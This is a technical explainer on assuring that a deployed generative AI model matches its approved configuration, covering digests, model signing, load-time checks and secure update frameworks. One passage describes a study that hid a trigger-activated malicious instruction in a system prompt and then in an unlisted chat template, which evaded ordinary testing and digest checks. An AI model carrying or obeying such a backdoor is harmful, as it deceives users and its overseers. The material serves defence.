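# Assurance ledgers and secure update pipelines for deployed generative AI

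## What it means for a deployed model to be the approved one

Generative AI systems produce text, images or computer code from a trained model, which is essentially a very large file of numbers (the weights) and software to run it. An organization that wants to use such a system for serious work normally tests one version, and someone with authority then approves that version for a stated use. People keep changing the system after it goes into service. The supplier retrains the model, an engineer rewrites its instructions, and an administrator patches the machines it runs on. The organization therefore needs a way to tell whether the version answering users months later is the one it tested.

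An *artifact* is any file or set of files that makes up a deployed system, and the *approved configuration* is the exact set of artifacts, software and settings that an authority has accepted for a stated use. The closest official term is *baseline configuration*, which the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines as a documented set of specifications that people have formally reviewed and agreed on at a given time, and that they may change only through change control. Change control matters as much as the review, because without it the system can change after approval and no longer match what the authority accepted.

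A product name is a poor substitute for that set. In April 2026 AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts. In May AISI reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved state of the weights) with the same name had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and had completed a second, previously unsolved simulation in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, the difference between 3 and 6 could be luck. But Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* also distinguishes an early internal checkpoint from a "much stronger" April version, and attributes part of a public disagreement about the model to people citing tests of the early one.

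### What has to match

A deployed model's answers depend on more than its weights. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) traces the parts involved, from data collection to the final reply, and most of the following list draws on it.

| Part of the system | How it can change under the same name |
|---|---|
| Weights | The supplier substitutes a newer checkpoint |
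| Adapter (a small add-on file that specializes a model) | Someone loads it onto a different base model from the one its makers used |
| Quantized copy (weights at lower numerical precision, to save memory) | The host runs it in place of the full-precision file |
| System prompt (standing instructions to the model) | An engineer edits a line |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | A stricter rule blocks answers that used to pass |
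| Retrieval index (a searchable store of documents that the system consults) | A new embedding model, which encodes text for the search, no longer fits the old index |
| Inference software and its settings | An operator raises the temperature, which controls randomness |
| Hardware and drivers | The work moves to another type or number of processors |

Several of these parts work only with specific other parts. An index works only with the embedding model that encoded it, and an adapter only with its exact base model. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that no dependency file records these couplings and that the system doesn't crash when one breaks. It keeps returning plausible but worse answers.

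The hardware row matters because the same model can produce different outputs on different hardware. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared identical models across 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size (how many requests the machine handles together). Computers round numbers as they add them, so a different order of addition gives a slightly different sum, which can change the model's choice of a word and all the text that follows. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9% across the 12 combinations in the common 16-bit format BF16.

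Changes to the prompt can do more damage and leave less trace. In *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) added a malicious instruction to the system prompt of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. The instruction took effect only when a trigger word appeared in the user's message. On the ordinary test suite, which never used the word, the altered system made the same decisions as the clean one on every task. On 58 held-out questions containing the trigger, 81% of its outputs were harmful. The larger Qwen2.5-14B carried out the hidden instruction every time.

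The paper gives a short proof that more testing of the same kind would not have helped. Let ε be the average distance between the output distributions of the altered and clean systems over the inputs that a tester draws from, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (entirely different). With N random samples, any test's advantage in telling the two systems apart is at most N × ε. If ε is one in a million, a thousand questions give an advantage of at most one in a thousand, and if ε is zero they give none. The proof does not cover a tester who guesses the trigger. The paper also treats matching decisions on a finite suite as establishing that ε is zero, which they do not quite do. In practice, though, a tester can ask reasonable questions and still miss a change completely.

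### Digests, signatures and keys

An organization can instead compare the parts themselves. A *digest* is a short fixed-length value that a program computes from a file. Changing any byte of the file changes the digest, and with a sound method such as SHA-256, nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same digest. The organization can record the digest of every part on the day of approval and later compute the digests again to check that they match. When Su and colleagues did this for a deployment with an altered prompt, five of the six entries matched. The entry for the prompt was f957c9 instead of the recorded c23ca1, which showed that the prompt was the part that had changed.

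Replies are a much worse basis for comparison, because an unchanged model may reply differently to the same input. *DiFR* (2025) cites an experiment in which one model, with its randomness turned off, produced 80 different outputs when given the same input 1,000 times.

Digests cover only the items someone thought to list, so a match is only as reliable as the list is complete. Su and colleagues moved their hidden instruction from the system prompt to the chat template, the wrapper that turns a conversation into the model's input, which their list omitted. Every digest matched and the ordinary tests passed, but 86% of outputs on the trigger questions were harmful. Raising the temperature, another unlisted setting, from 0 to 0.7 changed a third of the outputs without causing a mismatch. Digests also flag harmless changes. Rewording the prompt caused a mismatch although every decision stayed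 the same, so a mismatch is a reason for someone to investigate rather than proof of a problem.

A list of digests also needs protection, since an intruder who can replace a model can probably replace a text file stored next to it. A *signature* provides that protection. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. In practice the signer lists the files and their digests in a *manifest* and signs the whole list at once. The recipient checks the signature with the public key, recomputes the digests from the files on disk, and accepts the model only if all of them match. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), advises repeating the check just before the software loads the model into memory, because someone could alter the files after a check at download.

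NIST's *Digital Signatures* says a valid signature assures that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody has modified it since. The 2023 edition of NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* adds that the recipient can show the signature to a third party as evidence, which makes it hard for the signer to disown later. In August 2024 the US government approved two more signature standards, designed to withstand future quantum computers, which are relevant to records that must remain checkable for decades.

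All of this depends on custody of the private key, which covers where the signer keeps it, who can use it, and how others learn that it has been stolen. A signature shows that someone used the key, but not that the key's owner meant to. An attacker who can get at the machinery that uses the key doesn't need to steal it. In early 2026 attackers compromised the automated build process of LiteLLM, a widely used piece of AI software, and published a release that stole passwords and access keys from the machines that installed it. Cesarano and Monperrus cite the case to show how a compromised pipeline can put out malicious code with valid signatures, because the legitimate build system produced it. Recipients also need to have obtained the right public key by a route that the attacker did not control.

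### Two meanings of "attestation"

Specifications use the word attestation for two quite different things, and much confusion in procurement documents starts there.

In software, an attestation is a *signed statement* about an artifact or a step in its making. *Software attestations*, part of SLSA's framework for securing how software gets built, contrasts it with a bare signature on a file. A bare signature has a single meaning, such as "we made this" or "this is fit for use", which the signer and verifier have to agree on separately. A signed statement identifies the artifact by its digest and includes an explicit claim about it, such as which inputs and commands produced it.

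*Hardware attestation* here means a machine's report on its own software, signed by a key held in a processor. *RFC 9334*, an Internet Engineering Task Force architecture document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes the steps. The machine, called the "attester", gathers measurements of the software loaded on it and signs them. A "verifier" compares these measurements with reference values and a policy. A "relying party" uses the verdict to decide, for example, whether to send the machine patient records. The measuring begins in a component that is hard to alter, and each layer measures the next before starting it.

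A supplier's signed statement about a file doesn't show what a customer's server is running. The statement can be true when it is signed in January, and the server can still be running a different file in June. A fresh hardware attestation does cover the server in June, but only the parts that the hardware measured, and it doesn't show whether those parts are any good.

### Four claims that people run together

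"The model is verified" can mean at least four things.

The narrowest claim is that the files are intact, which can be checked against a digest from a trustworthy source. Verifying that they came from a named party requires a signature and some confidence in how that party protects its key. The signature provides little information about how the party made the files. As Cesarano and Monperrus put it, a digest authenticates a checkpoint without revealing anything about the process behind it. An attacker inside a legitimate training cluster could produce a poisoned model with entirely valid documentation.

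The supplier's signature does not show that *an authority approved* the release, because the supplier cannot consent on the customer's behalf. A release from last year with a known flaw can still be intact and authentic, and so can one from this morning that nobody at the customer has tested. Approval needs its own statement, signed by the person or office entitled to give it, that names the digests and the permitted use.

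Only testing provides evidence of whether the deployed model behaves acceptably, which is what most people want to know. CoSAI acknowledges that signing does not inherently guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. It encourages producers to sign test results, but each claim in its scheme ends with the words "as attested by identity A". The signature therefore shows who reported the result, but not whether the test was sound or covered the customer's use. A mismatch with the approved files does not prove that the model behaves badly either, since a reworded prompt breaks the match but may be harmless.

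Identity evidence matters because it connects the other claims to the deployed system. Test results describe a particular system, and without digests nobody can tell whether it is the one in use.

### Who controls the machine

How much of this a customer can check depends mostly on who runs the computer and who decides when to update it.

With a **hosted service**, the supplier does both. Customers send requests through an API, which connects their software to the supplier's, and see only the replies. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) lists changes the supplier could make behind a named endpoint without customers seeing them: a smaller model at busy times, a quantized copy, a cheaper system prompt, a smaller reasoning budget, or a stored answer to somebody else's similar question. The model name returned with the reply is the supplier's claim, as *Ventor-QTest* (2026) observes, and has no cryptographic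 backing.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines what nine companies that sell access to their own models disclose. All nine expose versioned names and seven publish quantitative safety results, but none gives outsiders a way to confirm that the system behind a reply is the one those results describe. One author did the scoring and the other audited it. They looked only at public material, so a large customer with a good contract may see more. They also found that Replicate, a hosting company, identifies each deployment by a content digest and keeps old versions available. This shows that suppliers could tie evaluations to versions, although the customer still relies on Replicate to run the files that the digest names.

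In a **customer-controlled cloud**, the customer holds the weights and runs them on rented machines. It can compute digests itself and delay an update until it has finished its own tests. The cloud company still controls the physical hardware and much of the software beneath the model. Changes can also come from shared base images, the prepackaged software environments on which many deployments are built. When the maker patches one, the systems built on it change too. Many organizations don't run models this way, because closed suppliers rarely hand over weights and open models can be expensive to run. *Ventor-QTest* notes that the smallest recommended installation of one version of the open model Kimi K2 takes 16 high-end processors.

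A **disconnected deployment** has no live link to the supplier or the internet, and updates arrive only by controlled transfer, so the supplier cannot replace anything without the site's knowledge. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that pinning a version takes either a neutral registry that cannot rewrite its history or a local copy of the artifact, and a disconnected site necessarily has the local copy. However, an urgent fix or notice of a withdrawn key reaches the site only when someone carries it in. Until then, the site may be running a version that its authority approved but that it should no longer run.

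### Who might cause a mismatch

Signatures work best against an **outside attacker**. In 2024 researchers found roughly a hundred models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, that ran malicious code on any machine that loaded them. A customer that accepts only models signed with keys it already trusts will reject both an impostor's upload and a genuine model altered in transit.

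Signatures protect much less against the supplier, which holds the key and can sign any version. The supplier may replace the model without bad intent, for example to save money at busy hours or because it believes the new version is better. To protect itself, the customer needs its own approval step and a copy of the files that the supplier cannot access.

The **operator**, who administers the running system, can change a prompt or switch off a filter after all the files have passed inspection. If the operator also reports the digests, the comparison proves very little. Su and colleagues exclude attackers who can forge the manifest from their study, and hardware attestation exists largely to counter such attackers. CoSAI also considers an insider at the producer, who might tamper with a model between the end of training and its publication, so it recommends signing the model at both points.

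An **honest mistake** involves no adversary and may be the most common case. Someone might update the embedding model and forget to rebuild the index. In an example from Cesarano and Monperrus, one person re-indexes the documents, another tightens a filter and a third edits the prompt, all independently and within the same two weeks. Answers get worse, and nobody can tell which change caused it. A dated record of every change would have been enough here, whether or not any keys were kept secret.

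*Assurance ledger* is a descriptive term for such a record, not the name of a standard. The ledger is an append-only log that ties each version of a model and its data to the tests, approvals and limits that apply to it. People can add entries but cannot alter or remove them without detection. Cesarano and Monperrus call for something close to part of such a ledger, a file that pins every component of an AI system and the couplings between them, which they describe as future work. Official guidance is also at an early stage. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* project includes model weights and configuration settings among the components to protect and plans a set of controls for generative systems. The project took its present name after an executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in federal usage. As of 20 October 2026, it had published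 only a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive models.

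## Signing model files

A record that ties a model to its tests has to identify the model's files exactly. Tools for this already exist, and the one suppliers have begun to adopt is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body that works on the security of open-source software. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (2025), by Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues at Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer, announced the first stable version in April 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (2025), by Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, introduced the file format that June.

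### From a folder of files to a signature

A language model usually arrives as a folder. Besides the weights, which may fill many files, the folder holds configuration files and a tokenizer, which cuts text into the units that the model reads. Signing every file separately would leave a hole, because, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out, users could then mix signed files that were never meant to work together. OMS signs the folder as one unit:

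1. The signer's tool computes a digest of every file. It can also split a very large file into pieces and compute a digest of each.
2. The tool writes a manifest, which pairs each file's path with its digest.
3. It signs the manifest with the signer's private key.
4. It saves the manifest, the signature and the material for checking them in one small file next to the model. The model's own files do not change.
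5. The recipient's tool checks the signature on the manifest, computes the digests again from the files on its own disk, and compares the two lists. Any difference makes the check fail.

Red Hat demonstrates this on a small IBM model, granite-3.2-2b-instruct. The check succeeds after signing. Deleting the configuration file config.json makes it fail with the error "Signature mismatch", although the weights have not changed.

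CoSAI notes that separate digests for each file also let users check only the files they intend to load. This is useful because model hubs, the sites from which people download models, often offer the same model in several file formats.

The signature covers the files in the folder. If the chat template is there, the manifest lists it, and the check would catch the kind of change that Su and colleagues hid in an unlisted template. The check would not catch a change to the system prompt, which the customer normally writes and stores elsewhere, or to a temperature that an operator sets when starting the model.

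### What the verifier has to trust

The recipient's tool has no default for whose signature to accept, so the person running it must supply a public key, a certificate or an identity. This choice matters more than any other part of the process, because anyone can sign any folder with their own key and produce a mathematically valid signature.

| Signing method | What the signer does | What the verifier has to trust |
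|---|---|---|
| Bare key | Keeps a private key and publishes the matching public key | That this public key really is the signer's, and that nobody has stolen the private one |
| Self-signed certificate | Adds a name to the key without any outside check | The same as for a bare key, since the signer wrote the name |
| Certificate from an authority | Gets an outside or company authority to vouch that the key belongs to the named signer | That the authority checks names properly and protects its own key |
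| Sigstore identity | Logs in with an existing account | The company that runs the account, Sigstore's certificate authority and its public log |

The signer can also keep the private key in a dedicated hardware device, which makes the key harder to steal. The verifier still checks signatures the same way.

Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, lets people sign without a long-lived key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the steps. The signer logs in through an account provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft and receives a token that identifies the account. Sigstore's certificate authority accepts the token and issues a certificate that stays valid just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore then records the signature and certificate in an append-only log, so that people can still check the signature after the certificate expires. A verifier names the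 account and provider they expect, and the tool rejects signatures from any other. An automated build process can sign the same way, with its workflow as the identity.

This protects against a thief who copies a key file and uses it for months. However, anyone who takes over the account or can edit the workflow can sign as the supplier. The public log lets the supplier notice a signature it did not make, but only if somebody monitors the log. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation for the October 2025 version of the tool, advises signers to do this and says that a program for it is still in development. It also classes the tool as alpha software.

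A company that does not want to depend on the public Sigstore service can run a private copy. It is then responsible for protecting the certificate authority and the log.

### Signing by NVIDIA and Kaggle

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has used OMS to sign every model it publishes in its NGC catalog. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company signs each model just before publication, and a "Signed" badge then appears on the model's page. The badge is only NVIDIA's claim that a signature exists. To verify the signature, a customer downloads the model, its signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, and runs the OMS tool.

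Under NVIDIA's instructions, customers download the certificate from the same NGC service as the model. An intruder who controlled that service could replace the model, signature and certificate with a matching set, and the check would still succeed. Customers can avoid this by downloading the certificate once, confirming it through a separate channel, and keeping their own copy to check later releases.

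The company that signs a model in the catalog is not always the one that made it. One of the models with the badge is a 131-gigabyte copy of Meta's Llama 3.1, signed by NVIDIA. The signature shows that NVIDIA published those files. To check whether they match what Meta released, a customer would need a signature or digests from Meta.

Google tried a different arrangement on Kaggle, its site for sharing models and datasets. In the prototype that OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes, authors upload models as usual and the site signs them automatically, using a short-lived Sigstore certificate in the uploader's name. The site then checks the signature and displays the result, and users can repeat the check themselves. Authors do no extra work, which is probably the only way to get most of them to sign. The weakness is that Kaggle runs the login, the signing and the display. Model signing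 eliminates the risk of a malicious or compromised hub altering a model only when the producer signs with a key or an account that the hub does not control, although CoSAI claims that signing eliminates this risk completely. With Kaggle's design, an intruder with enough access could sign an altered model in its author's name, and the author would have to notice the extra entry in the log.

### Signing claims about a model

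CoSAI's guidance, which its governing board approved in September 2025, treats a signature on files as the simplest of several signed claims. It sorts them into three kinds:

- An integrity claim is that model X has a certain digest. OMS signatures make this claim.
- A provenance claim is that someone produced model X by a stated process from stated inputs, such as a named dataset.
- A property claim is that model X has some property, for instance a certain score on a benchmark.

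The recipient decides in advance whose claims to accept and writes the decision into a deployment policy. The software checks the signer's identity against this policy before it checks the files. The policy can also contain rules unrelated to signatures, such as a ban on pickle, a file format that can run code when a program opens it. If a signer turns out to have made a false claim, the recipient can stop trusting that signer.

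That last step is weaker than it looks, because a customer can withdraw its trust only after discovering that a benchmark score was false, and the signature doesn't help the customer discover this. CoSAI also goes too far when it says that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability". A valid signature would make it easier to prove that a producer had released a faulty file.

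The tool does not yet do everything the guidance recommends. Its manifest can hold additional claims, but as of version 1.1.1, Sigstore described adding the contents of a model card (a document that describes a model and its results) as a future plan. For now, an organization that wants to bind test results to a model has to sign a separate statement that includes the model's digests.

### Checking at download and checking at load

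CoSAI's advice to repeat the check just before loading addresses what security engineers call a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. If an administrator checks a model on Monday and a server loads it from a shared drive on Friday, anyone with write access to the drive can replace the weights in between. Insiders are especially well placed to exploit this gap. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) cites an intern's sabotage of models inside ByteDance, TikTok's owner, in arguing for checking regularly and ideally before every use.

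A second check at load time shortens the gap from days to seconds or minutes but does not remove it. In most systems the CPU computes the digests, and software then copies the weights to the GPUs that run the model. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, point out that an attacker with access to GPU memory, or to the connection between the processors, could alter the weights after the CPU has checked them.

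A much simpler gap also arises when a program reads a file to compute its digest and then opens the file again to load it. Spoczynski and Melara's example code for loading a verified model does this, so someone who swapped the file between the two reads would get past the check. A program can avoid this by reading the file into memory once and using that copy both to compute the digest and to load the model.

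### The cost of hashing a terabyte

Checking a model's signature at every load requires computing digests of the whole model, and the largest models approach a terabyte. Reading a terabyte takes a little over three minutes from a drive that reads 5 gigabytes a second, and about 33 minutes from a network drive at half a gigabyte a second.

The processor may hash a model more slowly than the drive can read it. Gan and Ghodsi report that a CPU took up to 26 seconds, depending on the method, to hash GPT2-XL, an older language model that took up 8.6 gigabytes in their tests. At the slowest rate, about a third of a gigabyte per second, a terabyte would take about 50 minutes, and a drive that reads 5 gigabytes per second would be idle most of that time. OMS lets several cores hash different files at once, so eight cores at that rate would take just over six minutes if nothing else slowed them down.

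Spoczynski and Melara estimate "several minutes" for a 100-gigabyte model and possibly more than "tens of minutes" for one close to a terabyte. They also estimate 50 to 100 hours for a collection of 10,000 models averaging 50 gigabytes each, or only 6 to 12 minutes per terabyte. None of these figures were measured, and their spread suggests that the time depends heavily on the method and the machine.

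An organization that loads a new release once a month can tolerate any of these delays. They matter more to a company that starts new copies of a model all day as demand changes. Such a company will be tempted to check once and reuse the result, which reopens the gap.

### Moving the check to the GPU

Sentry, which Gan and Ghodsi built at Purdue University and presented in October 2025, computes the digest on the GPU after the weights are loaded there. In an ordinary hash such as SHA-256, each step depends on the result of the one before, so most of a GPU's thousands of small processing units would sit idle. Sentry instead splits the weights into 8,192-byte blocks and hashes many of them at the same time. It then combines the results in a Merkle tree, hashing them in pairs and repeating this until a single digest is left.

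The fastest version reads each layer of the model where it is already stored in GPU memory. Across five models it ran between 11 and 269 times as fast as the CPU, with the largest gain for GPT2-XL using the SHA3 hash. CPUs have special instructions for SHA-256, so the speedup with that hash was smaller, between 1.1 and 30 times across all the versions and models. For GPT2-XL, the fastest version needed 54 megabytes of extra memory. A simpler version, which first copies all the layers into one continuous block, needed an extra 8.6 gigabytes, as much as the model itself. Signing the digest took about 9 milliseconds.

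Another version produces a digest for each layer as well as one for the whole model. It is usually slower, but it lets an auditor confirm that fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) changed only the intended layers. Sentry can also check training data as it loads. With small batches of images, this took 13% of the total loading and processing time, compared with 41% on a CPU.

These results are encouraging, but the largest model tested was GPT2-XL, which fits easily on one GPU. A terabyte of weights would need at least 13 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and Gan and Ghodsi did not test a model split across GPUs. Their test machine also lacked full support for moving data directly from storage to the GPU, so it still passed through CPU memory. Sentry's digest covers the weights as laid out in memory, so it differs from the file digests in an OMS manifest. A supplier would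 have to sign both, and the tokenizer and configuration files would still need the ordinary check.

Spoczynski and Melara of Intel Labs proposed a similar scheme, also in October 2025. It builds Merkle trees on Intel GPUs, processes models in chunks when they exceed the GPU's memory, and recomputes only the affected branches when part of a model changes. They want to run the check and the model inside one protected hardware environment, which would close the gap between the processors. That part depends on a future Intel technology, and they list hardware attestation and tamper-proof checking as not yet available.

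Spoczynski and Melara's claims about speed are much less specific than Sentry's. They say that the time to check a 100-gigabyte model drops from minutes to seconds, and that a terabyte could take seconds "under optimal conditions". The terabyte figure is a theoretical limit, based on GPU memory that moves 3 terabytes a second. The data must first reach the GPU over a connection that they say carries 32 gigabytes a second, which takes about 31 seconds for a terabyte, and the drive in the earlier example still needs 200 seconds to read it. The better argument for checking on the GPU is that loading the model requires this transfer anyway, so the check adds only the hashing time.

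### How many models carry signatures

Nobody appears to have published a count of how many public models have OMS signatures, or of how many users check them. The closest study, *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), examined 128,338 model repositories on Hugging Face, all with at least five recorded changes between January 2015 and December 2023. It predates OMS and concerns signatures on individual changes to a repository, known as commits. The study found that these signatures were hard to check because Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys. The researchers could find few of the keys elsewhere, so they, like ordinary users, had to rely on the site's own label for whether a signature was good.

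Ordinary software offers a rough comparison. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.6% of 5.87 billion commits. Only 0.02% of the signed commits used certificates or Sigstore, two of the methods OMS supports.

Such totals can mislead, however. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) found that a third of 869,437 commits had correct signatures. But GitHub automatically signs any change that people make through its website. Without those commits and the ones made by bots, the share fell to 9.65% of the remaining 399,520. If hubs adopt the kind of automatic signing that Kaggle tried, the number of signed models could rise quickly without any more people checking the signatures. These studies do not measure that checking, which is what protects customers.

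### A valid signature on the wrong model

A signature shows who vouched for a set of bytes, but not whether the model is safe or whether anyone has approved it for a given use. An attacker can open an account, upload a model that steals passwords, and sign it correctly under that account's name.

A customer can enforce its own approval by adding a second signature. OMS keeps signatures in separate files, so after finishing its tests, the customer can sign the same folder with its own key and set its servers to load only models with that signature. A genuine new release from the supplier would then fail the check until the customer approved it. The permitted use still needs a separate signed statement.

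People often run model files that the supplier did not sign. Quantizing a model produces new files with new digests, and the original signature does not connect them to their source. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) examines this problem. CoSAI asks whoever makes such a copy to sign it, but users must still take that person's word that it came from the original model.

An outdated release also keeps its valid signature, so it will pass every check in the OMS tool even if an attacker presents it as the latest version.

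## Signing a sequence of updates

Suppose a company runs release 14 of a model, and someone finds that a certain phrase in a document makes the model reveal confidential records. The supplier fixes the flaw in release 15 and signs it with the same key it used for release 14. An attacker who controls the download server, or the network between it and the company, can still offer release 14 with its valid signature.

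To reject an outdated release, the company also needs a signed statement about which release is current, and its servers need to keep a record of the statements they have already received.

Engineers worked this out for ordinary software long ago. Mathewson (2009) described Thandy, an updater for the anonymity network Tor. Its designers assumed that attackers would run some of the download servers and might take over the main one. Thandy led to The Update Framework (TUF), a general design that can protect many kinds of updater. In *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*, Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010) argued that an updater has to verify that an update's contents are authentic, that the update is recent, and that its files belong together. The popular updaters they examined mostly protected the contents, but none used signed files to show that an update was recent.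 Those that protected timeliness mostly relied on the encrypted connection to the server, and the key for that connection has to be on the server, where an intruder is likely to find it.

### Four roles and their keys

With TUF, a publisher signs small metadata files that describe its releases and leaves the releases unchanged. Four roles sign the metadata, ideally with different keys.

| Role | What its metadata contains | Where its keys belong | Attack it mainly stops |
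|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The public keys for all four roles, and how many signatures each role needs | Offline | Continued use of a stolen key |
| Targets | The size and digest of each file on offer | Offline | Substitution of a different file |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of all the targets metadata available at one time | Offline, though some publishers automate it | Mix-and-match, in which a client gets files from different releases |
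| Timestamp | The version number and digest of the latest snapshot | Online, because a program signs it again and again | Freeze, in which an attacker hides a newer release |

Every metadata file also has its own version number and expiry date. A client, the program that fetches updates, reads the root metadata first, then the timestamp, snapshot and targets metadata. It downloads the model only after reading all four, and stops at the size listed in the targets metadata. This limit prevents an attacker from filling the disk with endless data, which an administrator might not notice quickly when the real file is a terabyte.

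### How a client rejects release 14

Suppose the metadata had these version numbers:

| Metadata | While release 14 was current | After release 15 came out |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | 200 | 230 |
| Snapshot | 50 | 51 |
| Targets | 31 | 32 |

A server that has installed release 15 has stored the numbers in the last column. The attacker replays the old files, starting with timestamp 200. The server compares 200 with 230, discards the file without ever downloading the old model, and reports a possible rollback attack.

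An attacker who had stolen the timestamp key could sign timestamp 231, pointing to snapshot 50, but the server would reject it because the last timestamp pointed to snapshot 51. With the snapshot key as well, the attacker could sign snapshot 52 and list targets 31 in it, but the server would reject that too because snapshot 51 listed targets 32. To get release 14 accepted, the attacker would also need the targets keys, which would allow them to install any other file too. Samuel and colleagues' analysis of stolen keys likewise found that installing malicious software takes the keys of all three roles, or those of the root role. If a publisher keeps the timestamp and snapshot keys on one online machine, however, an intruder there needs only the targets keys in addition.

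The rollback check depends on the server's record of earlier updates, so The Update Framework (TUF) specification requires clients to write accepted metadata to permanent storage. This requirement is easy to break by accident. Morphir's *Tool release metadata*, which describes one open-source project's use of TUF, forbids cache cleanup from deleting the trusted root metadata but treats cached timestamp, snapshot and targets files as disposable. A model server that did the same would have to keep the highest version numbers somewhere else. Servers started from a prepared disk image have a similar problem, since each one starts with only the records in the image.

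### A server that never learns of release 15

Version numbers don't protect a server that still runs release 14 and has never seen the metadata for release 15. An attacker can keep sending it timestamp 200, and the server can't tell that a newer release exists.

Expiry dates limit how long this freeze can last. If the timestamp expires after two days, the server will notice within two days that it has no fresh one. Samuel and colleagues recommend that timestamps expire quickly, but not before download servers have had time to copy new files from each other. They accept root metadata that lasts several years in some projects, because frequent signing exposes the most important keys. An attacker with the timestamp key can prolong a freeze until some other metadata file expires.

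Implementers have to be careful with the order of the checks. In The Update Framework's list of steps, a client that receives a timestamp with the version number it already has stops without an error before it reaches the expiry check. A program that followed the steps literally could accept the same old timestamp every day until the root metadata expired. The client should therefore also check the expiry date of its stored timestamp. Because all of these checks use the server's clock, an attacker who can set the clock back can defeat them.

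Even a perfect implementation can't prevent a freeze. Mathewson acknowledged that an attacker can still stop Thandy's updates from arriving, though users can tell that it is happening. TUF leaves the response to the updater. Uptane, which adapted TUF for cars and trucks, advises that a vehicle's computer should still be able to start its installed software after the metadata has expired. This seems right for most models too, since otherwise anyone who could block updates could also shut down the service. The organization has to decide who receives the warning and how long the old release may keep running. Sites without a network connection need separate rules for expiry.

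### Files from different releases

In a mix-and-match attack, every file is genuine but the combination is wrong. An attacker might offer the weights from release 15 with the adapter from release 14. If the publisher signs the whole model as one folder, the manifest already prevents this. The snapshot role is useful when different people publish the parts, because it lists which versions were available at the same time.

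Two files can be available at the same time and still be incompatible. If a supplier published a new embedding model in the morning and the matching index in the afternoon, a snapshot taken at noon would accurately list the new model and the old index, which don't work together. TUF lets a publisher add dependency information to the targets metadata, but the updater has to act on it.

TUF also does not cover installation, so a power cut halfway through could leave new weights next to an old index. Uptane does not guarantee that a group of updates will succeed or fail together. A model server can avoid the problem by preparing the full set of new files in a separate folder and switching to it only after checking every digest.

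### Threshold keys

In August 2008, intruders broke into systems that the Linux distributions Fedora and Red Hat used to sign software. Fedora's server held a signing key protected by a passphrase, and staff typed the passphrase on that same server. At Red Hat, the intruder got several malicious versions of a widely used program signed, although Red Hat believed its custom hardware had kept the key safe. Samuel and colleagues treat stealing a key as equivalent to being able to get anything signed with it, because clients cannot tell the difference.

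A threshold requires several keys to sign the same metadata. If a role has *n* keys and needs *t* signatures, an attacker must steal *t* keys, and the organization can lose *n* − *t* keys and still sign. Uptane gives 5 of 8 as an example for the root role and 3 of 4 for targets, where an attacker must steal three keys and the organization can lose one. For the timestamp role it suggests 1 of 2, which protects against losing a key but not against theft.

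The benefit can be very large if the keys are independent. If an attacker has a 1% chance of stealing any particular key in a year, the chance of stealing at least three of four is roughly 4 × 0.01³, or 4 in a million. Real keys are rarely this independent, and Samuel and colleagues say that nobody can clearly quantify these risks. Keeping all four keys on one laptop gives no more protection than a single key, and giving them to four people who sign whatever a colleague sends them gives little more.

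In *CHAINIAC*, Nikitin, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues (2017) proposed that the independent parties who sign a software update also jointly check that it follows the release policy and that the finished program matches its source code. The policy check would carry over to models quite easily, but the second check would be much harder because it would mean repeating the training.

### Replacing keys

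Keys need replacing when staff leave, a key gets lost, or someone may have stolen one. The root role replaces them by signing new root metadata that lists the new keys.

A client accepts a new list of root keys only if it is signed with enough of the old keys and enough of the new ones. If version 1 needs two signatures and version 2 needs three, version 2 must have at least two signatures from version 1's keys and three from its own. The client moves up one version at a time, so a server that has been switched off for two years can still catch up, provided that the publisher has kept all the intermediate files.

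Stolen keys can also cause damage that lasts after the publisher replaces them. In a fast-forward attack, thieves use the keys to raise a version number to, say, a billion. The publisher's next legitimate file, number 231, then looks like a rollback. To recover, TUF clients delete their stored timestamp and snapshot metadata whenever the root role replaces the timestamp or snapshot keys.

If someone steals a full threshold of root keys, the publisher cannot recover safely by remote update. It has to deliver new root metadata by a separate trusted route, and TUF's designers advise assuming that attackers already control the affected machines. Less severe leaks can also be slow to repair. After signing keys for Android phones leaked, Chainguard's *Principles for secure software distribution* noted that manufacturers could replace the keys with an update, but might first have to re-sign existing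 releases, and users would still have to install the update.

### The supplier publishes and the customer approves

TUF on its own makes the publisher's latest release available whether or not a customer has approved it. Uptane separates the decision to release an update from the decision to approve it, although its designers did so mainly to limit the damage from an intrusion.

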